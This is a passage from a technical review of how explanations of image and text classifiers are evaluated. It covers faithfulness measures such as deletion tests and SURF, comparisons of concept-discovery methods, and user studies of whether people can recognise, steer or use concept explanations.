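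They prove that this happens even for a linear model. Setting a pixel to zero changes the output by the pixel's weight times its value, and adding random noise changes it by the weight times the noise. Take one pixel with weight 1 and value 0.9, and another with weight 3 and value 0.1. Zeroing them changes the output by 0.9 and 0.3, respectively. Adding noise with an average of 0.5 changes it by 0.5 and 1.5 on average. Zeroing therefore rewards methods that multiply weight by value, while noise rewards methods that report the weight alone.

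Insertion rankings were much more stable, but because of a flaw in the test. An insertion test starts from a picture that is all fill, and 80% of the score accumulated while the pictures were still very unlike anything the classifier had learned to handle. The test therefore mostly rewards methods that quickly make the pictures resemble ones the classifier can handle.

Picard and colleagues found that none of the existing fills they tried, including one based on inpainting, both removed information and kept the picture realistic. With most fills, the classifier still confidently predicted some class when the fill covered the whole picture. They propose using a picture optimised so that the activations in the network's second-to-last layer are all zero, which improved the trade-off between removing information and staying realistic. For vision transformers, *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*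 (2026), a case study on breast scans, recommends blocking the network's attention to the removed patches instead of painting over them. Both methods require access to the network's internals, so neither works on a true black box.

### SURF: rebuilding every output

Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, abandon deletion. They study methods that discover concepts inside an image classifier without labels. These methods describe each concept as a direction in the network's activation space and assign it an importance for each class.

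These methods were originally tested in incompatible ways. ACE greys out the pixels that show a concept, MCD inpaints them, one of CDISCO's two tests sets some of the network's weights to zero, and CRAFT sets the concept's own score to zero. Kumar and Ahuja object that nobody knows how to delete a concept completely without disturbing others, and that deletion can push the picture or the activations off the data manifold.

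Their alternative, Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF), starts from three requirements:

- The surrogate should be as simple as possible, because it stands for the reasoning a reader must do to get from the explanation to the prediction.
- It should use every part of the explanation, including the importances. Otherwise wrong importances would cost nothing.
- The score should count errors on all classes, not only the predicted one.

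SURF's surrogate predicts the score of class i as

ŷᵢ = Σₖ αᵢₖ · Pₖ(h; Vᵢ).

Here h is the list of activations that enters the network's last layer, Vᵢ holds the concept directions for class i, Pₖ is how much of concept k the method finds in h, and αᵢₖ is that concept's importance. SURF takes all of these from the explanation without training anything.

The formula copies the form of the last layer itself, which computes (apart from a constant)

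yᵢ = h · fᵢ = ‖fᵢ‖ · (h · fᵢ/‖fᵢ‖),

where fᵢ is the layer's list of weights for class i. An explanation with one concept per class, pointing in the direction of fᵢ and with the length of fᵢ as its importance, would therefore reproduce the network exactly.

SURF reports two errors. One is the average absolute difference between the real and rebuilt class scores. The other compares the probabilities computed from those scores:

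probability error = average over pictures of ½ · Σᵢ |pᵢ − p̂ᵢ|.

If the model gives probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to three classes and the surrogate gives 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the error is ½ · (0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 0.2, meaning the surrogate puts a fifth of the probability on the wrong classes. Kumar and Ahuja report both errors because class scores have no fixed scale, while mistakes on unlikely classes may not show up in the probabilities.

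### Checking the measure with random explanations

Nobody knows the true faithfulness of an ordinary explanation, so Kumar and Ahuja built three whose order is known in advance. The perfect explanation uses the last layer's own weights. The partly random one keeps the correct concepts but draws the importances at random. The fully random one draws both at random. They compared SURF with the measures that accompanied two earlier methods, ICE and ConceptSHAP, on a ResNet-50 trained to recognise the 101 kinds of object in the Caltech-101 collection. These are the probability errors, averaged over ten runs:

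| Measure | Perfect | Random importances | Fully random |
|---|---|---|---|
| SURF | 0.000 | 0.862 | 0.883 |
| ICE's measure | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.882 |
| ConceptSHAP's measure | 0.865 | 0.865 | 0.125 |

ICE's measure rebuilds the activations from the concepts and passes them through the real last layer. It doesn't use the importances, so its score is the same even when they are random. ConceptSHAP's measure doesn't use them either, and it gave the fully random explanation a much higher score than the perfect one.

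ConceptSHAP's strange result probably comes from the training of the small network that its measure uses to rebuild the activations. In the perfect case, that network picked the model's top class only 9% of the time, although the concept scores it received determine the class exactly. With a different training objective, the error was 0.883 for all three explanations. Either way, the measure depends too much on how well this second network trains to be reliable.

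The check suits SURF, since the perfect explanation has the same form as SURF's surrogate, but it also exposes a weakness. With random importances, the surrogate's top class still matched the model's for 97.5% of pictures, yet its probability error was almost as large as for a fully random explanation. The random importances lay between 0 and 1, which probably shrank the class scores and spread the probability over many classes. SURF therefore heavily penalizes an explanation for having the wrong scale, even when it gets the top class right.

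*Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations* (2024) had earlier tested such measures the way psychologists test questionnaires, by checking whether they give similar results when repeated or applied to different parts of the data. A measure must be repeatable, but that isn't enough, since ICE's measure gives the same wrong result for random importances every time.

### Seven concept-discovery methods compared

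Kumar and Ahuja then scored seven methods on the same Caltech-101 classifier, allowing five concepts per class. A sparse autoencoder scored best. This is a network that represents activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once, and learns to rebuild the activations from those few.

| Method | How it finds concepts | Probability error | Same top class as the model |
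|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | Learns a shared list of features | 0.195 | 99.2% |
| HU-MCD | As MCD, but from segments outlined by SAM | 0.384 | 99.7% |
| MCD | Groups several directions into one concept | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| ICE | Splits activations into non-negative parts | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| CRAFT | As ICE, then splits concepts into sub-concepts | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| ConceptSHAP | Learns directions that preserve accuracy | 0.882 | 6.3% |
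| CDISCO | Uses singular value decomposition | 0.932 | 0.2% |

Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the seven is faithful. Four of them nearly always reproduce the top class, so they would have scored almost perfectly on a test of the top class alone. But some of the error comes from scale. ICE and CRAFT calculate importances from how sensitive the output is to each concept, and their developers did not design these numbers as weights in a sum. The errors in the table may therefore matter less to someone who only wants to know which concepts are most important.

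The sparse autoencoder also had more freedom, because it could describe each picture with any five of 505 concepts shared among all the classes. Most of the other methods had five fixed concepts per class, found only on pictures of that class. "Car" concepts describe a flamingo badly, and SURF counts the resulting error in the "car" score. Kumar and Ahuja also left out the remainder term that MCD and HU-MCD normally use to account for the rest of the activations, because it cannot be shown to a reader as a concept.

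The sparse autoencoder's lead did not hold in every test. Its probability error was 0.226 on a second network, InceptionV3, but 0.567 on a third, VGG11. In predicting facial attributes, its surrogate reached 81.9% accuracy, compared with 96.6% for MCD's. On a model that estimates age from a photograph, its surrogate was off by 3.67 years on average.

Adding concepts did not reliably help. For CDISCO, CRAFT, ConceptSHAP and ICE, it helped little or made at least one of the two errors worse. The sparse autoencoder improved at first and then fluctuated. Only MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily, and they soon levelled off. This plateau gives a practical rule for choosing the number of concepts, which developers had previously set arbitrarily, at 10 for ICE and 25 for CRAFT.

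HU-MCD beat MCD only when both had few concepts. Its developers had cited a deletion test to claim that it was more faithful, without limiting the claim to such cases.

### What carries over to surrogates on edited inputs

SURF works only on concepts read from a network's final layer. The step from that layer to the class scores is linear, so a linear surrogate can in principle be exact. It can't be exact for concepts from earlier layers, and someone with only black-box access can't read any layer. SURF also never edits an input, so a low error means that the concepts and importances add up to the model's outputs, not that removing a dog from an image, for example, would change the output by the stated amount.

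The three requirements are still useful for surrogates like LIME. Explain Any Concept fails the simplicity requirement because its surrogate contains a copied network layer that a reader cannot follow. LIME's linear surrogate meets it, but its R² is normally computed using every patch, while the reader sees only the top five. R² should be computed using only the coefficients shown. LIME also explains one class at a time, so its explanation for "husky" doesn't show that a patch which raises the "husky" score may raise the "wolf" score just as much.

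The randomisation check applies directly to surrogates. Shuffling the surrogate's coefficients should worsen its score. SURF's errors would also suit InterVLS, which needs only the model's outputs. *FaCT* (2025) avoids the approximation, but only for new models. It presents image classifiers in which the concepts' contributions add up exactly to each class score.

### ConceptSMILE: testing where concepts come from

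Concept methods also depend on their concept detectors. In *ConceptSMILE*, Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues (2026) test these detectors by reversing the usual arrangement, with ordinary image patches as the units and concepts as the outputs. They cut 40 retinal photographs, ten from each of four public collections, into about seven superpixels each, then made 50 altered copies of each photograph by blacking out different combinations of superpixels.

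Two systems scored every copy for lesions, blood vessels and the optic disc (the spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye). MedSAM, a version of SAM for medical images, outlined the structures, and Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model, answered a fixed question about them. For each concept, a surrogate predicts how far the score moves from its original value when particular patches are blacked out. The surrogate explains what the detector responds to, not how a diagnostic model uses the concept.

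The XGBoost surrogate, which adds up many small decision trees, fitted MedSAM with an average R² of 0.85 and the vision-language model with 0.51. LIME-style linear surrogates reached only 0.53 and 0.33. But XGBoost does worse on SURF's first requirement, because a reader can't follow hundreds of trees. Boosted trees can also come close to memorising 50 examples with seven yes-or-no entries each. When Mollapour and colleagues tested the surrogates on held-out copies of one photograph under poor imaging conditions, R² for the optic disc sometimes fell below zero, which is worse than always predicting the average.

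To test attribution, they checked whether the patches that the surrogate ranked highest contained the right structure. An area under the ROC curve (AUROC) of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means that every relevant patch outranks every irrelevant one. MedSAM scored 0.59 to 0.91 for blood vessels but only 0.18 to 0.41 for lesions, so patches without lesions tended to rank above patches with them. The vision-language model scored 0.48 to 0.56 on two of the collections, which is close to guessing. Its attribution accuracies for the other two collections match R² values in another table of the paper almost digit for digit, so they were probably copied by mistake.

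To test stability, Mollapour and colleagues added a date or a hospital logo to the photograph and measured the overlap between the old and new explanations, where 1 means no change. With a date added, MedSAM's explanations of the optic disc scored at least 0.96, while the vision-language model's scored 0.43 to 0.67. For lesions, the vision-language model scored at least 0.98 and MedSAM scored 0.43 to 0.60. However, the vision-language model located lesions at close to chance level, so its explanations of them were stable but inaccurate.

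The measures disagreed most about the vision-language model's score for blood vessels. In one collection, the surrogate's R² was only 0.06 with one of the two weightings, but the correlation between how much relevant evidence was black and how far the score moved was 0.59, higher than for any other concept in that collection with either system. The concept could therefore look useless or reliable, depending on which number was reported.

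The study is small, and black patches are as unrealistic in retinal images as in other images. Mollapour and colleagues also tried Google's Gemini, but sending it many altered medical images seemed to trigger the provider's usage restrictions. Perturbation tests need many queries, which the owner of a black-box model can refuse.

### Features and concepts on the same test

A few recent studies score feature-level and concept-level explanations on the same measures. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) combines a map of which pixels matter with maps of where named concepts, such as "yellow beak", appear. It can add concepts to an existing pixel method without changing the rest of the procedure, which isolates the contribution of the concepts better than most comparisons do. Adding concepts to SHAP on ImageNet improved the insertion score from 47.5 to 57.0 and the deletion score from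 15.5 to 9.8.

Part of that gain may arise because *ConEx* weights each concept by blacking out its region and recording how far the classifier's probability drops, which is nearly what a deletion test measures. Elisha and colleagues therefore also used FunnyBirds, a set of artificial birds whose parts can be removed cleanly to measure how much each one matters. *ConEx* scored 0.78 for covering all the important parts, against 0.76 for the best pixel method, and 0.64 against 0.61 for highlighting only important parts. These gains are much smaller, even though *ConEx* was given the same parts that the test removes (beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail) as its concepts. *ConEx* also uses the network's internal layers, so its results don't show what a black-box surrogate would achieve.

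*Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses* (Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2025) compares its method, ConceptX, with TokenSHAP, which gives every word or word fragment a Shapley-style score. ConceptX scores only words with substantial meaning, and some versions replace a word with a neutral alternative or its opposite instead of deleting it. The test keeps the highest-ranked words of a prompt, replaces the rest with dots, and measures how similar the new response is to the original response. On 1,000 prompts and three language models, ConceptX matched or beat TokenSHAP.

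These "concepts" are single words, so the result has more to do with choosing better words than with moving to broader ideas. Leaving out words like "the" and "is" would help almost any method that can keep only a few words. A random ordering of only the meaningful words would show how much the scores themselves add, but Amara and colleagues' random baseline ranks all the words.

None of these tests has a known right answer for the effect of a broad concept in ordinary text. *LIBERTy* (2026) introduces a benchmark that does, using counterfactual texts generated from an explicit model of how the concepts affect one another. On an earlier benchmark, CEBaB, many popular methods estimated the effects of concepts poorly and often did no better than simple matching, which finds another text that differs in the concept and compares the model's two outputs.

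## Do readers understand and use these explanations better?

Deletion tests and R² can be computed without readers. Studies with people vary in what they ask participants to do. Some ask them to recognise or name a unit, and others ask which explanation they prefer. The most demanding studies ask them to predict the model's output or identify which properties the model relies on. Success at one of these tasks often doesn't mean success at the others.

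### Recognising and naming concepts

Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, tested whether people recognise the concepts found by HU-MCD, one of the seven methods in Kumar and Ahuja's comparison, and by two older methods, MCD and ACE. Forty-one people recruited online each answered 15 questions. Each question showed a photograph with one region highlighted, next to five groups of example pictures, with each group representing one concept from the same class, such as "zebra". Participants matched the region to a group, ticked the groups they found recognisable, and described each of those in one or two words.

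| Measure | HU-MCD | ACE | MCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regions matched to the right group | 70% | 43% | 31% |
| Groups called recognisable | 67% | 46% | 50% |
| Groups called recognisable and given a unique description | 61% | 38% | 38% |
| Similarity of different people's descriptions of one concept | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Similarity of descriptions of different concepts in a class | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

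MCD's results show that people can recognise a concept without being able to tell it apart from others. Participants recognised half of MCD's groups but matched fewer than a third of the regions correctly, because many of its concepts looked alike. If three groups all show stripes, a person can recognise each group and still not know which one a highlighted stripe belongs to.

ACE builds its concepts from superpixels and HU-MCD from SAM's outlines, but the two methods also group segments differently and use different ways of hiding the surroundings from the network. The outlines therefore may not fully explain the gap between their scores. The absolute scores are also uncertain, because participants could choose up to three groups, which makes a lucky match easier, and the researchers excluded anyone who scored below 20%. More importantly, participants didn't have to say anything about the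 classifier, so a method could score perfectly with concepts that the classifier ignores.

Longer lists make concepts harder to recognize. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) recruited 125 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks. Those who received concept explanations looked at ten photographs and marked which concepts on a list appeared in each. With 8 concepts on the list, they found 72% of those present and spent a median of 17 seconds per photograph. With 16 concepts they found 61%, and with 32 they found 57% and took 46 seconds. InterVLS starts from 584 concepts, although its penalty removes some of them from each explanation.

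### Steering latent factors

Latent factors have no names, so a matching test has no correct labels to compare answers with. Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, let people adjust the factors instead. A participant sees a target picture and a second picture with one slider per factor. Moving a slider changes the code, and the decoder immediately redraws the second picture. The participant tries to make the two pictures match closely, and may skip a question after 30 or 45 seconds. Someone who understands the factors should know which slider to move and in which direction.

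Ross and colleagues first used data whose true factors they knew. One set consisted of small shapes that varied in form, size, rotation and position, and the other of curves made by adding a wave to a straight line. For each set, 15 people tried three models: an ordinary autoencoder, a VAE, and a model whose sliders controlled the true factors. These are the shares of questions they completed:

| Data | Ordinary autoencoder | VAE | True factors |
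|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | 15% | 51% | 75% |
| Curves | 34% | 63% | 83% |

For handwritten digits, which have no known factors, a separate group of 15 people tried each model. They completed 38% of the questions with the ordinary autoencoder and 40% with the VAE, so the VAE's advantage almost disappeared. They completed 62% with a VAE trained to make its factors independent, and 73% when that model also learned from digit labels. This fits the earlier argument that a little extra information can settle what the factors mean.

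Ten students did the same task while thinking aloud, five of them with five-factor models. For the model with digit labels, they named one factor "number", "digit" or "class", and several called another some form of "rotation". They could name very few of the ordinary autoencoder's factors. When students didn't understand the sliders, they moved each one in turn and watched the match score. So people can solve some questions without understanding the factors, but the low completion rates suggest that this strategy often fails.

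Ross and colleagues also tried a more conventional quiz, in which people looked at static examples and judged whether one factor was low, medium or high. On the curves, participants scored 81% with the ordinary autoencoder and 65% with the true factors. They were matching pictures by eye, which was easy with the autoencoder because some of its examples looked so alike. One true factor was how far a wave had shifted, and a wave shifted by a full cycle looks the same as one that hasn't moved, so participants couldn't tell "low" from "high". On a poorly designed quiz, people can therefore score higher with the less understandable code.

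Feeling that one understands the factors is also different from being able to use them. When the model with digit labels had ten factors instead of five, the completion rate was almost unchanged at 71%, but the students' average rating of their own understanding fell from 3.6 to 2.4 out of 5. These were different groups of people, and the student groups were tiny.

The digit models that people could steer best also lost more detail. The mean squared reconstruction error was 15.5 for the ordinary autoencoder, 20.8 for the model with digit labels and 25.4 for the one with independent factors. The study had no classifier, so it tested whether people understood the code, which is only the first step towards understanding a surrogate fitted to it.

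### Which explanations people prefer

Knab and colleagues come closest to testing the units alone. They showed 87 people LIME explanations of 20 photographs, made with SAM's outlines or with one of the four older segmentation algorithms. Participants rated each explanation from 1 to 5, based on the predicted class and their intuitive understanding. SAM's version received the top rating most often and had a significantly higher average rating.

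People evidently like explanations made of whole objects, but a neat outline of a dog looks like a good explanation for "dog" whether or not the classifier relied on the dog. The raters could not tell that SAM's version did worse than two of the others on one faithfulness test.

Ramaswamy and colleagues showed participants how many of the model's predictions an explanation could reproduce with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts, and asked which they would choose. Of the participants, 33% chose 16 concepts, 28% chose 8, 21% chose 32 and only 6% chose 64. The researchers recommend an upper limit of 32.

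That limit is rough. It depends on how much accuracy each extra concept added in the chart, and recognition was already worse at 16 concepts than at 8. The participants also knew little about machine learning, and a developer looking for a bug might accept a longer list. A short list may lose little anyway, since Kumar and Ahuja found that even the methods that improved steadily with more concepts soon levelled off.

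### Predicting the model's output

Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested whether participants could predict the output of a model that classifies scenes such as bedrooms and kitchens. The explanation was a logistic regression surrogate, fitted to predict the model's outputs from the objects that people had labelled in each picture. As participants marked the concepts they could see, the software added up their weights and displayed a score for each of four possible scenes. A comparison group saw ten example pictures for each scene instead of concepts.

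| Explanation | Correct predictions | Median time per picture |
|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 64.8% | 17.4 seconds |
| 16 concepts | 63.2% | 27.5 seconds |
| 32 concepts | 63.6% | 46.2 seconds |
| Example pictures | 60.0% | 11.6 seconds |

Guessing would give 25% accuracy. Accuracy was less than five points higher with concepts than with examples, the standard deviations were between 22 and 30 points, and the concepts took longer to use. The two accuracy figures also measure slightly different things, because the comparison group chose a scene themselves, while the prediction for the concept groups is the scene with the highest score given the concepts a participant marked.

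The researchers used only pictures for which the surrogate agreed with the classifier when given the correct concepts, so anyone who marked every concept correctly would have scored 100%. People fell about 35 points short entirely because they missed concepts or marked ones that weren't there. A surrogate can therefore match the model perfectly on the pictures it explains and still give wrong results when people use it, because they have to identify the concepts themselves.

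When the number of concepts rose from 8 to 32, recognition fell by 15 percentage points but prediction fell by only about one. One likely reason is that the added concepts had small weights, so missing them rarely changed which scene came first. People also predicted the classifier equally well with 8 concepts as with 16, so the popularity of 16 doesn't indicate better prediction.

Liu and colleagues report larger gains for UnCLE, which edits concepts with generative models. They recruited 18 graduate students who had experience with machine learning but no expertise in explaining its models. In each test, a student saw a photograph, the classifier's label for it, and one explanation. The student then judged whether each of five edited versions of the photograph would keep that label. In a second task, students judged whether the label would change. Each task had ten tests, and students were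 told to answer "no" if they couldn't decide.

| Question | Explanation | "Yes" answers | "Yes" answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the label stay the same? | Scores from Explain Any Concept | 57.0% | 63.9% |
| Will the label stay the same? | Rules from UnCLE | 60.0% | 72.0% |
| Will the label change? | Scores from Explain Any Concept | 29.3% | 82.8% |
| Will the label change? | Rules from UnCLE | 36.1% | 97.0% |

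The students made more positive predictions with UnCLE's rules than with Explain Any Concept, and more of those predictions were right. But both methods use objects outlined by SAM as their units, so this compares two forms of concept explanation, not concepts with superpixels. Under one of UnCLE's rules, the label would be "space shuttle" as long as a highlighted area remained. With Explain Any Concept, the students saw a score for each object and had to judge whether the remaining scores were high enough. They could read the answer directly from the rule, so it should have an advantage whatever the units are.

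Liu and colleagues also screened the students with a deliberately counter-intuitive explanation and kept only those who followed it, so that the answers came from the explanations and not from the students' own ideas about space shuttles. The study therefore measures how often readers who follow the explanations are right. Other readers may reject an accurate explanation because it looks odd, or trust a wrong one because it looks sensible.

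There was no group without an explanation, so the gain over looking at the pictures alone is unknown. In *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025), participants first classified 20 beer reviews and 20 news items without an explanation, then predicted the model's output with one and rated how understandable, plausible and helpful it was. However, each explanation showed how much every concept contributed to each class for that same text, so a participant could pick the class with the largest total without learning anything that would help with the next text. Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by asking about altered pictures.

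Studies with people are slow, so *ConSim* (2025) proposes using language models in place of human participants. The model reads a concept explanation and tries to predict the classifier's output. This makes it easier to compare many methods, but the results may not carry over to people. A language model reading a list of 32 concepts doesn't get bored and take shortcuts. It also doesn't have to find the concepts in a picture, which was the main difficulty for Ramaswamy and colleagues' participants.

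### Finding out what a model relies on

In the 2016 husky experiment, more students named snow as a clue after seeing LIME's patches. But the experiment had no comparison group that spent the same time looking at more pictures and predictions, which might have worked as well. *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) included that comparison.

They generated pictures of two imaginary animals built from blocks, called Peeky and Stretchy, which differ in leg position. They also biased the data so that colour and block shape were related to the kind of animal. By changing one property at a time, they found that their classifier relied mostly on leg position, then on colour, then on block shape. Changing the background or the animal's posture did not move the output in a consistent direction, so the correct answer for those two was "irrelevant".

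Of the 240 people who completed the study, 192 gave usable answers. Each saw one of three kinds of explanation. The simplest was a grid of 50 pictures sorted by the classifier's output, from "very certain" for one animal to "very certain" for the other. The second highlighted regions of example pictures to show concepts that an algorithm had discovered in the network. The third showed counterfactuals, which are versions of a picture altered to change the output.

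To generate the counterfactuals, Sixt and colleagues built the classifier as an invertible network φ, which turns a picture x into a code z = φ(x) and can turn any code back into a picture. The classifier's output is w · z + b, where w is a list of weights. A counterfactual is

x̃ = φ⁻¹(z + αw),

and its output differs from the original by exactly α‖w‖². Participants saw rows of pictures in which α gradually increased. They then judged whether each of five properties was relevant to the classifier, so guessing would give 50%.

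| Property and correct answer | Grid of pictures | Counterfactuals | Discovered concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legs (relevant) | 85.9% | 100.0% | 45.8% |
| Colour (relevant) | 59.2% | 82.3% | 32.2% |
| Block shape (relevant) | 93.0% | 90.3% | 32.2% |
| Background (irrelevant) | 95.8% | 79.0% | 18.6% |
| Posture (irrelevant) | 70.4% | 71.0% | 32.2% |
| Average | 80.8% | 84.5% | 32.2% |

People shown the discovered concepts did worse than if they had guessed. More than four in five wrongly called the background relevant. Participants complained that the highlighted regions covered the entire animal, when they had expected only the part that mattered. A region also can't separate colour from shape. This is strong evidence against showing discovered concepts as highlighted regions, but weaker evidence against concepts in general, because these concepts had no names and their correlation with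 the classifier's output was only 0.21 to 0.34.

Counterfactuals did about as well as the grid on average, with no statistically significant difference. They were better for finding the colour bias, which many people missed in the grid, but worse for judging whether the background mattered. Sixt and colleagues traced the errors about the background to tiny side effects of the edits. On a scale from 0 to 1, the counterfactuals changed the position of the legs by 0.662 and the background colour by only 0.045. In their written answers, 21 people mentioned the change in the background, and 12 of them took it as a sign that the background mattered.

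This is a warning for methods that rely on generative editing, such as UnCLE. The setting was unusually favourable because the generator was the classifier run backwards. Someone explaining a black-box model needs a separate generator, which will probably introduce larger side effects. The participants were also careful readers. All held academic degrees, and 145 other people dropped out or failed a check, such as a comprehension test, before the main analysis.

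### Readable concepts, conflicting explanations

Naming the concepts solves some of the problems in the animal study, but an explanation can be easy to understand and still depend on unsuitable photographs. Ramaswamy and colleagues fitted their logistic surrogate to the same scene classifier twice, using a different collection of labelled photographs each time. The main concepts for "hockey arena" included "grandstand", "goal" and "ice rink" with ADE20k, but were "plaything" and "road" with Pascal. For "corn field", they were "field", "plant" and "sky" with ADE20k, and included "tire" and "dog" with Pascal.

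Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the explanations differ because the collections contain different things. Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal's pictures and 0.5% of ADE20k's. A reader would probably be suspicious of a dog in the explanation for a corn field, but might not question "chair" in the explanation for a legislative chamber. "Chair" was important there with ADE20k and missing from the list with Pascal. Asking people whether they recognise the concepts would not expose this problem. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using labelled pictures that resemble the model's training data, but this advice is hard to follow because few collections have concept labels.

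They also question whether the classifier could be using such concepts at all. A kitchen explanation listed "work surface", "stove", "cabinet", "refrigerator" and "doorframe", and each of these was harder for a simple detector to recognise than kitchens were for the classifier. A network that can't reliably detect a stove is unlikely to recognise kitchens by their stoves. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the concepts, because the classifier was trained end to end on scenes, while the concept detectors were linear models added to another network's features. However, using features from a scene network made no significant difference.

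### Concepts against patches

None of these studies isolates how the representation affects people's ability to predict a model's output. Knab and colleagues varied only the segmentation, but they collected ratings rather than predictions. In the 2025 and 2026 studies, Grobrügge and colleagues compared three concept methods, Liu and colleagues compared rules with scores, and *FaCT* had 38 people judge whether concepts were interpretable, with and without a map of the pixels that activated them.

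In *A Human-Centered Validation of the Explainability-Performance Coefficient*, Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2026) scored explanation methods by how well a model performs when it keeps only the features ranked as relevant. Methods with higher scores agreed more closely with a sentiment dictionary and with image regions that people had marked. Oliva and Lago-Fernández describe these tests as human-centred, but nobody used an explanation in them. As with the hand-marked malaria cells, such agreement shows that an explanation matches what people consider relevant, not that they can use it.

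A direct test would give patches to one group and concepts to another, then ask both to predict the model's output for new inputs. Both groups would have the same black-box model, type of surrogate and removal operation. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) uses a similar design to study the correctness of explanations instead. Participants learned from heatmaps to predict the output of a simulated time-series classifier, and the groups differed only in how much of the heatmap overlapped the true region (100%, 85%, 70% or 55%). The final test had no heatmaps, so participants had to apply what they had learned.

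Applying this to patches and concepts is harder because changing the units also changes how well the surrogate fits. If the concept group predicted better, it could be because its explanations were easier to read or because they were more accurate. The researchers would first have to match the two sets of explanations on faithfulness, using a measure that doesn't favour larger units.
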